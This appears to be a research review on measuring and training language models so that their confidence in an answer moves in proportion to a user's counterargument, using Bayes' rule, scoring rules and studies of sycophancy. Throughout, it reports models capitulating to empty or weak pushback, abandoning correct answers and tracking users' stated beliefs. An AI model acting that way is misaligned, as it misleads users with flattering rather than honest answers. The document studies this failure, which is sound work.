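# Training language models to adjust their confidence in proportion to a counterargument

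## Changing an answer and changing a probability

Users often dispute a chatbot's answer, sometimes with a good argument and sometimes just by asking "Are you sure?" The language model behind the chatbot can keep its answer or drop it. It can also keep the answer but lower the probability it assigns to it by as much as the objection warrants. Training models to do this draws on research into sycophancy, which is accommodating what a user believes or wants at the expense of sound judgment, and on the statistics of forecasting, which provides rules for revising probabilities and scoring them afterwards. Researchers get a model's probability for an answer either from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words or by asking it to state a percentage.

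### One challenge, worked through

A model answers a question with two possible answers and gives its choice a probability of 0.90. A source that is right 70% of the time on such questions then gives the other answer. How far should the model lower that probability?

If the model's 0.90 is accurate, it is right on 900 of 1,000 questions of this kind and wrong on 100. On the 900 it gets right, the source disagrees only when the source is wrong, which happens 270 times. On the 100 it gets wrong, the source disagrees whenever the source is right, which happens 70 times. The model's answer is therefore correct in 270 of the 340 disagreements, or 79%. So when the source disagrees, the model should keep its answer but become visibly less sure, going from 0.90 to about 0.79.

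Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new information arrives, reaches the same figure in one multiplication. Statisticians call the probability before the information the prior and the probability after it the posterior. The multiplication works on odds, meaning p/(1−p), so a prior of 0.90 becomes odds of 9. In the odds form, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out, the calculation runs:

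posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

posterior odds = 9 × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 3.86

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the answer is right, divided by how probable it is if the answer is wrong. Here the evidence is the disagreement, which has probability 0.3 if the answer is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. Odds of 3.86 convert back to a probability of 3.86/4.86, or 0.79.

Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds start at 2.20, the disagreement adds −0.85, and they end at 1.35. The −0.85 is the evidential weight of the challenge, which is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio and therefore the shift in log odds that it warrants. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good ranked the topic almost as high as probability, and he pointed out elsewhere that the logarithm was in use well before Claude Shannon's information theory.

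On this scale, a challenge has the same weight whatever the model's initial probability, but the resulting change in probability depends on that starting point. A challenge from the same source should lower a model's probability from 0.60 to 0.39, from 0.90 to 0.79, and from 0.99 to 0.98. Only the model that starts at 0.60 should change its answer, because its prior is below 0.70, the point at which a model is exactly as reliable as its critic.

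These figures assume that the source's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If both tend to fail on the same questions, 0.3 and 0.7 are the wrong numbers for the ratio. The figures also depend on the number of options. With four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the same 70% source has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and should lower the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.75. An empty challenge, such as an "Are you sure?" that the user sends whether or not the answer is right, has a likelihood ratio of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the model's confidence should not change.

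Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested a very similar case in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then told them that another model with a stated accuracy, such as 70%, had picked the other one. When Google's Gemma 3 12B could not see its own first answer, it changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule allows.

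### Errors in the size of the shift

Capitulation is lowering confidence in an answer by more than the challenge warrants, and stubbornness is lowering it by less. Proportional updating means shifting the log odds by the evidential weight of the challenge. The comparison below shows some possible responses from the model that starts at 0.90 and hears from the 70% source.

| Probability after the challenge | Shift in log odds | Shift as a multiple of the warranted one | Answer changes? | Error |
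|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | No | Stubbornness |
| 0.88 | −0.20 | 0.2 | No | Stubbornness |
| 0.79 | −0.85 | 1 | No | None |
| 0.60 | −1.79 | 2.1 | No | Capitulation |
| 0.40 | −2.60 | 3.1 | Yes | Capitulation |

Under this definition of the errors, a model should usually change its confidence at least slightly when a user disagrees, which some anti-sycophancy work overlooks. A user's opinion is evidence, though often weak. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) bases its measurements on this point, because a model that shifts after hearing the user's opinion may be flattering the user or making a valid update, and the shift alone does not show which. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) similarly describes factual sycophancy as giving a user's assertion more weight than its evidence justifies.

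They add the condition that whether an update was warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the revised answer is true, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes true. This condition is easy to accept but surprisingly hard to build into a score.

### What a count of changed answers misses

Early tests of how language models respond to challenges counted changed answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) replied to five AI assistants with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and found that Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested ten models on seven classification tasks, using similar challenges. The models changed 46% of their answers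 on average, and accuracy fell by 17%.

Those results exposed a real failure, since a challenge with no content should not change a model's confidence. But an answer changes, or flips, only when the model's confidence crosses a threshold. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) defines this threshold using S₀, the model's margin for the true answer before any pressure. S₀ is the log probability of the truth minus the log probability of a false alternative, which on a two-option question is the log odds. Pressure toward the false answer reduces this margin by an amount called the push, and the answer flips only if the push is larger than S₀. A flip count does not record smaller pushes, so the first four rows of the table above would all score the same.

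A low flip rate can therefore come from a small push or from a large margin between the model's answer and its runner-up. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured the two separately in 13 open models, some trained only on raw text and some also trained to act as assistants, a stage known as post-training. Within a given model, placing the sentence "I think the answer is X" before the question produced a push that varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the margins varied severalfold. Post-training multiplied the typical margin by somewhere between two and twenty, while accuracy mostly rose by much less. Post-trained models therefore flipped less often in this setting than the same models before post-training, even though they were no harder to push. Their larger margins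 protected wrong answers from correction as much as they protected right answers from bad suggestions.

Yao and colleagues found that when the user's suggestion came in a later message, after the model had answered, several post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. They call an update that is the same in both cases compliance rather than a response to evidence. That is right if "the same" refers to the rate of abandonment. It would be wrong if it referred to the change in log odds, because Bayes' rule requires the same challenge to shift the log odds equally for firm and loose answers. To abandon firm answers as often, a model must shift their log odds much further, and nothing in the user's suggestion justifies the larger shift.

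A flip count also doesn't measure how far a model's probability moves past the threshold. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, a 2026 study of models under peer pressure, reports that after harmful flips, models gave the new, wrong answer a mean probability of 0.92. In the worked case, reaching 0.92 for the other option would take a shift of about 4.6 in log odds, more than five times what the 70% source warrants. A flip count would record that shift and a drop from 0.90 to 0.49 as one flip each.

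Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object that a single flip rate does not distinguish corrections from capitulations. In their arithmetic tests, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. Some flips also had nothing to do with the challenge, so a raw flip rate overstates the effect of pressure. When Huang and Zhang deleted the user's objection and simply asked again, Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed up to 26% of its answers in one arithmetic setting.

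Flips are more informative when sorted by correctness. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses four rates instead of one (sycophancy, regression, correction and self-correction), depending on whether the model's first answer was right and whether the user's opinion was. Laban and colleagues had already separated flips away from right answers and flips away from wrong ones. GPT-4 abandoned 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so its flips were some evidence of where it was likely to be mistaken. It still lost accuracy because about 88 of every 100 first answers were right, so it abandoned roughly nine right answers and fewer than four wrong ones.

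But sorting answer changes by correctness brings in luck. Across the 340 disagreements, a model that always drops its answer would make 70 corrections and 270 capitulations, although it did the same thing on the same evidence every time. The split between good and bad updates therefore describes the questions more than the model. Accuracy after the challenge has a related problem. Any posterior above 0.50 keeps the original answer, which is right in 270 of the 340 cases, so a model that moves to 0.51 scores the same as one that moves to 0.79 or one that stays at 0.90.

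A test that rewards models for rarely changing their answers also favours models that seldom respond to any suggestion, even from a reliable source. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user and one suggested by a source the prompt described as reliable, on a mix of questions where the suggestion was wrong and questions where it was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it would score better on such a test. But Opus 5 also adopted the reliable source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 may be less responsive to suggestions in general, or it may have been more confident in its initial answers. The researchers acknowledge that differences in initial confidence could explain part of the pattern across models. Adoption rates cannot separate the two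 explanations, but probabilities measured before and after the suggestion could at least show how far each model moved.

### Scoring the probability itself

Judging a model's probabilities requires a score that depends on them. The most familiar standard is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.80, about 80% of those answers are correct. Calibration alone is a modest requirement, because a model that is right on 75% of questions can meet it perfectly by giving every answer 0.75, which doesn't help users tell which answers to trust.

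A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the two best-known examples. In both, q is the stated probability that the answer is correct, a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and a lower score is better.

Brier score: (q − a)²

Logarithmic score: −a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q)

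The proof that the Brier score is proper takes two lines. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected score for stating q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest, at zero, only when q = p.

For the 340 disagreements, where p is 0.79, the rule distinguishes between responses that are equally accurate. A model that states 0.79 has an expected Brier score of 0.163. The expected score worsens to 0.175 if the model stays at 0.90 and to 0.201 if it falls to 0.60. On a single question, a model that stayed at 0.90 and was right still scores better than one that moved properly to 0.79. Over many questions, this luck averages out and the proportional response scores better.

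The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. It is infinite when a model gives probability zero to an answer that proves correct, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1. Damani and colleagues show that this difference affects what a training reward encourages when the model also chooses the answer it is scored on.

The shift that earns the best score is not always the proportional one, usually because the model's starting probability was wrong. Suppose the model says 0.90 but is right on only 75% of such questions. A proportional update after a disagreement takes the model to 0.79, but the same update takes the true odds from 3 to 1.29, which is a probability of 0.56. A proper scoring rule rewards moving towards 0.56, whereas a standard that measures only the size of the shift accepts 0.79. Atwell and colleagues deliberately use the second kind of standard.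 They test whether a model's posterior follows from its own stated prior and likelihoods, which requires no answer key and so can cover moral judgments and other questions without one. However, this test doesn't catch an overconfident prior. The released models that Yao and colleagues tested were overconfident, giving their answers median probabilities between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy.

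### How training changes a model's responses

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make example responses to prompts more probable. To teach updating this way, someone has to supply the right posterior for each example.

Preference optimization needs only a comparison between responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes two responses to a prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other without training a separate model to score them. The two responses can be two posteriors, and Atwell and colleagues marked the one closer to Bayes' rule as better. Using human raters to choose the better response carries a known risk, since Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which response people preferred.

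In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, the model generates a response, a program scores it, for instance by comparing the answer with a key, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version, samples several responses to one prompt and compares each one's reward with those of the rest of the group. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues point out that this gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer and so encourages overconfidence. They instead have the model state its confidence along with its answer, and subtract the Brier score of that confidence from the reward. They applied this method to ordinary questions, with no one disputing the answer. No published training run appears to have used reinforcement learning to reward a model for shifting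 its stated probability in proportion to the strength of a counterargument written in ordinary language.

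## Measuring how confidence moves when a model is challenged

To measure how far a challenge moves a model's confidence, a researcher needs two probabilities for the same claim. The researcher first asks a question, records the model's answer, and gets the model's probability that this answer is correct. After sending the challenge, the researcher uses the same wording and method to get the model's probability that the original answer is correct, even if the model now gives a different one. The shift is the log odds of the second probability minus the log odds of the first.

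Evaluators should also run the same conversation with an uninformative message in place of the challenge. Huang and Zhang found that models change some answers when a user merely repeats the question, so only the change in confidence beyond that baseline can be attributed to the challenge. Asking about confidence in a copy of the conversation also helps, because it keeps the model's first estimate out of the context when the challenge arrives.

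### One claim, asked about twice

The measurement should track the model's confidence in the same answer before and after the challenge. Suppose a model is 80% sure of A, the user objects, and the model is now 80% sure of B. Comparing its confidence in its first answer with its confidence in its last would show no change. But A and B can't both be right, so its confidence in A has fallen to at most 20%. With only two options, the log odds of A fell from 1.39 to −1.39, more than three times the shift that the 70% source in the worked case warrants.

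*Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of spatial and physical reasoning in models that take images, reports figures that are easy to misread in this way. The models' answers changed a great deal between test conditions, yet no model's mean confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any of them. The study's conclusion that the confidence figure doesn't alert a user to the revision is fair, but it would be wrong to conclude that the models' probabilities hardly moved. In one condition, Gemini 3.8 Flash's mean confidence was 0.982 before the second message and 0.978 after it. A model that switched answers at those values would have cut its confidence in its first answer from 0.982 to at most 0.022, a shift of about −7.8 in log odds.

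To get the missing number, the researcher has to ask about A directly, or ask about every option and divide each figure by the total. Subtracting from 100% is unreliable because models' probabilities often don't add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summed models' confidence in four mutually exclusive options. The average total ran from roughly 198% to 315% when the model appeared to have given the answer itself, and from 135% to 243% when the user had supplied it.

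A prompt from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) could be used for both readings. It contains the question, the options and the model's earlier answer, and has the model rate how likely that answer is to be correct, in ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each class spans 0.1, so the rating would not capture a drop from 0.99 to 0.98. The prompt also labels the answer as the model's own, which can raise the model's confidence in it, so both readings should include the label or both should omit it.

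### Three ways to get the number

The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. This works on any chatbot, but the same model gives different figures for the same question. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) asked models to rate themselves repeatedly. For Claude, the average standard deviation within a question was 0.021 on one set of questions and 0.127 on a harder set. The warranted drop in the worked case, from 0.90 to 0.79, is 0.11, so on the harder set a researcher would learn very little from a single reading before and after the counterargument.

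The tone of a message can also change a model's stated confidence without changing much else. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), short critical, approving or irrelevant cues before the question all raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the model's internal probabilities. A rude challenge and a polite one with the same content may therefore produce different readings for reasons unrelated to updating.

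Token probabilities avoid asking for a number. Before a model writes each token (a word or part of one), it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. Kumaran and colleagues took the logits of "a" and "b" at the point where the model was about to name its answer, and converted them with the formula

confidence in option i = exp(xᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/τ)

where x is the logit and τ is a temperature. At τ = 1 this gives the model's ordinary next-token probabilities, which are often too extreme. Kumaran and colleagues chose the temperature that made confidence match accuracy best on 40,000 questions, which for Gemma 3 12B was 3.3. With two options the temperature simply divides the log odds. A raw probability of 0.999 has log odds of 6.9, which becomes 2.1, or a confidence of 0.89.

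A temperature fitted to unchallenged answers may be wrong for challenged ones. If the right temperature after a challenge is twice the fitted one, the first reading is correct but the log odds of the second are twice as large as they should be. A true fall from 0.90 to 0.79 would then look like a rise from 0.90 to 0.94. The method also requires logits, which companies often withhold. It is also limited for models that reason at length, because they have usually settled on an answer by the time they write the letter, so the letter's probability is close to 1 even if the earlier reasoning expressed doubt.

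Repeated sampling avoids both problems. The researcher asks the same question many times and counts how often the model gives its original answer. This method needs many samples, about 90 answers before the challenge and 90 after it to separate 0.90 from 0.79 by two standard errors on a single question. A model can also repeat a misconception every time, so its consistency is not the same as its probability of being right.

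These methods can give conflicting results for the same exchange. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured confidence in four ways on the same transcripts of short-answer questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy was flat or rising, while the probability of the answer's wording often rose on the same turns. The third measure, the probability that the model calls its own answer true when asked, hardly changed when the user asked again or agreed, but fell by 0.26 on average when the user pressed a plausible wrong answer. The fourth was the score from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Tran trained the probe to recognise correct first answers, but its score rose both for errors the model kept and for errors it corrected.

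Some of this disagreement may arise because the model changes its answer when challenged, and the wording probability and the probe both measure confidence in its current answer. That doesn't explain the disagreement in cases where the answer stayed the same. Until someone shows that stated percentages and token probabilities agree on challenged answers, shifts in the two are best treated as different measurements.

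### Why stated percentages hide small shifts

Models that can report their confidence as any whole percentage use few of the possible values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on three sets of questions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

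This bunching can hide a shift or exaggerate it. If a model rounds to the nearest 10% and its confidence drops from 90% to 88%, it reports 90% both times. If its confidence drops from 86% to 84%, it reports 90% and then 80%, so a shift of 0.16 in log odds looks like one of 0.81. Reports of 100% are worse because their log odds are infinite. The researcher has to replace them with something like 99% or 99.9%, and the choice between those two changes the starting log odds by 2.3, nearly three times the weight of the 70% source's objection.

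*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) accounts for rounding when it measures a model's inconsistency. A model that only ever reports 25, 50, 75 or 95 will round 43 to 50, however consistent it is. The study derives the smallest error possible with such a limited set of values and counts only error above that minimum as inconsistency. A similar allowance would make sense when measuring shifts in confidence.

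Coarser scales help a little. Dai and Wang found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100. For GPT-5.2, however, their efficiency measure, which equals 1 when the model uses all the information available to it, rose only from 0.92 to 0.95. Confidence still bunches on smaller scales. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B used seven values on a scale of 0 to 9, mostly the top two. Combining several signals works better. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) reports that single stated confidence scores ranked answers well but took few distinct values, and that combining several signals produced more distinct values in 22 of 25 combinations of model and dataset.

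Why do models bunch? Dai and Wang suspect habits about numerals, since round numbers are common in the text that models learn from. One would expect training with a proper scoring rule to break such habits, but Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, show why it may not. Before any such training, three open models put fewer than 5% of their reports below 0.5, and they bunched at high values on wrong answers too. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model actually tries. If πᵢ is the probability of stating value i, uᵢ is the expected reward for stating it and J is the average reward, then the gradient on that value's logit is

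πᵢ (uᵢ − J)

If a model says "60%" in only one of a thousand responses, training pushes it towards 60% at most a thousandth as strongly as the difference in reward otherwise would. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the Brier-based reward of Damani and colleagues, the model's confidence came closer to its accuracy on average, but the model got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

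*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used algebraically the same reward on factual questions and got better results. Before training, the model gave high confidence numerals to most answers, right or wrong. Afterwards it gave low numerals to many wrong answers, and the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers widened. So the reward can undo bunching in some settings. The two experiments used different tasks and models, and neither shows which difference mattered.

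The low end of the confidence scale matters for challenged answers because, after a strong objection, the right probability for the original answer is often below 0.5. A model might assign low probabilities more readily to an answer it has just abandoned than to one it is still giving, but none of these studies tested that.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence from token probabilities instead of having the model state a number. It reserves two tokens, H and L, and defines confidence as the probability of H divided by the combined probability of H and L. The log odds of that confidence equal the logit of H minus the logit of L, so a shift after a challenge would be the change in this difference, with no rounding or sampling noise. Training can also adjust this measure directly, since a small change in the model's parameters produces a small change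 in the measured confidence, which is not true of a number the model has to pick. On code problems, confidence measured this way spread across the whole range, while models trained to state a number still clustered on a few values. The paper studied unchallenged answers in mathematics and code, so a model trained on those may need retraining before its confidence after a challenge can be measured meaningfully this way.

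### Reading confidence from prose

Users rarely see a percentage. They see "that's probably right" or "there is some evidence for this", and a model can give ground in such phrases without changing its answer. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure that directly. They wrote 349 propositions and had models generate about 32 user messages on each, some sceptical, some neutral and some convinced. Two further models then judged each message and each reply by asking what someone who said this would consider a fair bet on the proposition. The judges' answers give a probability v for the user's apparent belief and c for the belief that the reply expresses. For each proposition the researchers fit

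log odds of c = α + β × log odds of v

and the Pander Score is the average β times 100. A score of 0 means that replies don't track the user's stance. At a score of 28, a user who sounds 90% sure instead of 50% sure would move a reply from 0.50 to about 0.65.

Among the leading models of August 2026, scores in conversation ranged from 1 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, with Claude Fable 5 rising to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70. The test used only tasks where the truth of the claim mattered, such as writing a report to justify discharging a patient, so ordinary obedience doesn't fully explain the increase.

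The judges agreed fairly well with people, and the median correlation for the replies was 0.77. The exact scores are less reliable than the ranking. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on messages written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those by Gemini 3 Flash, a gap as large as most of the differences between models.

A score of zero is good here only because Botas and colleagues removed messages that contained new evidence. As they point out, a model that ignored every argument would also score well. The score also compares different opening messages, so it doesn't measure how a model responds when a user disputes an answer it has already given. Researchers could easily apply the fair-bet method to that case by using the same proposition to judge the model's replies before and after the challenge.

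### Advice from a source of known accuracy

The latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues comes closest to a controlled measurement of a challenge. The experimenters made up the advising model, so they could set its answers and accuracy. In the full design, its stated accuracy was between 50% and 100%, and it agreed with the tested model's first answer, disagreed with it, or gave an answer that the prompt blanked out. The same prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B went through 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

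Hiding the model's first answer from it let the researchers record its initial confidence and then test it as if it had never answered. This isn't possible with human subjects, who remember what they said. The researchers compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal observer, a calculation that applies Bayes' rule to the model's initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. The table gives the average gap between the two. A positive figure means the model was more confident in its first answer than the ideal observer.

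| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Blanked out | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agreeing | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Opposing | −0.300 | 0.086 |

When the answer was hidden and the model received no advice, its confidence was almost exactly right. Opposing advice then moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, as described earlier, while agreeing advice moved it only 1.10 times as far. If the model had merely overrated its adviser, it would have overreacted to both kinds of advice.

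Those ratios compare changes in probability and would be different on the log odds scale. If the average ratio held for the worked case, the model's confidence would fall from 0.90 to about 0.63 instead of the warranted 0.79. In log odds, that drop is roughly twice the warranted one.

Showing the model its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21, although the answer was not new evidence. Under opposing advice, the model switched 39% of the time when its answer was visible and 85% of the time when it was hidden. To check whether the model was just copying, Kumaran and colleagues asked it a trivial question, which of two numbers is even, and displayed a wrong answer as its own. The model dropped that answer 75% of the time, so it was not just copying. When they credited the visible answer to a different model, the effect disappeared, with switching rates of 33% when the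 answer was shown and 31% when it was hidden. The extra confidence seems to depend on the answer being the model's own.

When the first answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed with it, nearly every answer below a certain confidence threshold changed, and few above it did.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence at which Bayes' rule changes the answer | Confidence at which Gemma 3 12B changed half its answers |
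|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

A perfect Bayesian that always picks the likelier answer would have an even sharper transition than the abrupt ones the paper emphasizes. The problem is where the model's transitions occur. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no evidence, yet its disagreement still overturned half of the answers that the model held with 0.77 confidence.

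GPT-4o showed the same two biases. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model couldn't follow advice at all, so there was nothing to measure. The prompt complicates the benchmark by describing the adviser as trained on exactly the same data. A reader might infer that the two models share mistakes, which the ideal observer doesn't take into account. That could explain some of the overreaction, but hardly the overreaction to advice no more accurate than a coin flip.

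### How much of the prior survives

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, asked what happens to a model's existing preferences when someone proposes an answer. One of their problems is 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, with a calculator message that gives 137. They write the log odds of the proposed answer against another answer, after the message, as

final log odds = w × prior log odds + tilt

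The tilt is the push from the message, and w is the weight on the model's prior belief. A rational receiver has w = 1, because Bayes' rule adds the evidence to the full prior.

To estimate w, they measured the probability of each of several wrong values before any message and again after a message proposed it. If one value starts one unit of log odds ahead of another, it should still be one unit ahead after each has been proposed. Across nine models on arithmetic, between 0.20 and 0.65 of that lead remained. Over 51 combinations of model and subject, including word problems, logic and physics, w ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. In every model tested on arithmetic, w was lower when the value came from a tool than when it came from a user.

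A low weight does the most harm to answers a model holds firmly. The next table applies a weight of 0.4 to the 70% source when the push from the evidence is exactly the right size.

| Confidence before | After, by Bayes' rule | After, with a prior weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

This is an extrapolation, because the estimates compare different values for one problem rather than firm and loose answers to different problems. But it would help explain why the post-trained models that Yao and colleagues tested gave up firm answers nearly as often as loose ones. It also predicts that the prior's weight shrinks with each message, so a weight of 0.4 becomes 0.16 after two messages. Kawada and Kellis found the order effects that the formula implies.

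The tilt was large, between 7 and 36 units of log odds, but it is harder to judge whether that is too much. A large tilt can be correct when the answer can be any number, because a mistaken source is unlikely to name any particular wrong one. If a source is right 70% of the time and its errors spread evenly over 999 wrong numbers, the correct tilt towards the number it names is about 7.8. The prior weight is better evidence of a fault, because its correct value is 1 however reliable the source is.

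Their results also matter for how to elicit confidence. When asked separately whether a proposed solution to a logic problem was valid, models often correctly said no. But when the solutions they had rejected were suggested to them while they solved the problems, they adopted between 93% and 100% of them. So even an accurate probability, if elicited in a separate question, may not predict what the model will tell the user.

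### Evidence that arrives over several turns

Coin flips give a cleaner reference because the right probability after each flip is known. In *BayesBench* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues showed seven open models up to 100 flips, one per turn, and asked each model to predict the next. If all possible biases of the coin are treated as equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), so seven heads in ten flips give 0.67. The researchers measured each model's confidence in heads from its token probabilities, and swapped the order of the options to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

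The models usually moved in the right direction, but smaller ones often stayed too near 0.5, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The larger models' overshooting may be partly an effect of the question. If a coin favours heads, the best prediction is heads every time, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on the word "heads" may be choosing well instead of overestimating the bias. This doesn't explain the smaller models' undershooting. Asking for the chance of heads as a percentage would help to distinguish a good choice from an overestimate.

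Debates can test a model's confidence without a known correct answer, because only one side can win and the two sides' estimates of their chances should total about 100%. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round debates among ten models and after every speech collected each debater's private estimate of its chance of winning. Average confidence rose from 72.9% at the start to 83.3% by the last round, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides ended above 75%. When models debated copies of themselves and the prompt gave their chance of winning as exactly 50%, average confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

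Opposition made models more confident in these debates but much less confident in the latitude experiment. The tasks differ in that a debater is assigned a side, has just written a speech for it, and rates its chance of winning rather than of being right. The debater's own argument also stays visible throughout, like the visible first answer in the latitude experiment, which may partly explain why its confidence rises.

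### Assertion against argument

Ordinary challenges come without a stated accuracy, so a model has to judge them by their wording. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and used one model's answer to challenge the other. Some versions of the challenge gave the challenging model's full reasoning in a formal prompt, one gave only its answer in the same formal style, and one just asserted "The answer should be X."

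Across eight models, the model switched to the suggested answer 56.1% of the time when given full reasoning, 24.1% when given only the answer in a formal prompt, and 84.5% when given the answer as a casual assertion. The last two challenges contain the same information, so the 60-point gap between them comes from wording. Some models may have treated "The answer should be X" as a correction from someone who knows, or even as an instruction. Tone is only one of the differences, because the formal prompts also told the model to weigh the new material against its earlier analysis and the casual assertion did not.

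About half of the original answers were wrong by design, so frequent switching is reasonable if models mostly switch away from wrong answers. When challenged with a casual assertion, they gave up 93% of their wrong answers and 76% of their right ones. When challenged with full reasoning, they gave up 66% and 45%, so they switched less often and were slightly better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Models also responded somewhat to the quality of the arguments. When a judge model scored both sides, successful rebuttals scored higher on average than the original reasoning, and failed rebuttals scored lower.

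Tran found a related pattern by splitting messages into parts. Telling a model it was wrong rarely fixed an error, although it did unsettle correct answers. Supplying the right answer fixed many errors, whether or not the user also said the model was wrong, and supplying a plausible wrong answer did comparable damage. A test of proportional updating therefore has to control whether the challenge names an alternative answer. Otherwise, a strong argument that doesn't name one may seem less persuasive than a bare assertion that does.

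Kim and Khashabi counted switches, so their results don't show how far any probability moved.

### How a model can be both stubborn and too easily moved

The findings seem to conflict, because models keep their answers and grow more confident when opposed, yet they also overreact to disagreement and discount what they thought before. The latitude experiment shows how one model can do both. With its first answer hidden, opposing advice left Gemma 3 12B 0.300 below the ideal observer. The same advice left it 0.086 above when the answer was visible, as in a normal chat. Seeing its own answer more than offset the overreaction, so a researcher who looked only at the second figure would have found a slight underreaction and missed two much larger errors in opposite directions.

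A second way to reconcile these results depends on what counts as the prior. Kawada and Kellis proposed answers to models that had not yet written one, so the weight they measured applies to a preference that exists only in the model's probabilities. An answer seems to influence the model more than that preference did once it is written down and attributed to the model.

Suppose that a visible answer adds a fixed bonus to the log odds and that the model multiplies the weight of any opposition:

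final log odds = prior log odds + bonus + multiplier × evidential weight

Take a bonus of 1.5 and a multiplier of 2, which are illustrative values and not estimates, and a model that starts at 0.90.

| Accuracy of the opposing source | Warranted confidence | Model's confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.98 | Rises for no reason |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.88 | Stubbornness |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.33 | Capitulation |

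The errors cancel when the source is right about 82% of the time. The model's confidence changes too little when the source is less reliable than that and too much when it is more reliable, even though the model treats evidence the same way in both cases. A test with challenges of a single strength would reveal only one of these faults, or neither if that strength were near 82%. Training that only rewarded the model for standing firm could raise the bonus and leave the multiplier unchanged. The model would then change its answer less often and respond even less to weak objections, but a strong enough objection would still move it too far.

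## Deciding how far an argument should move the probability

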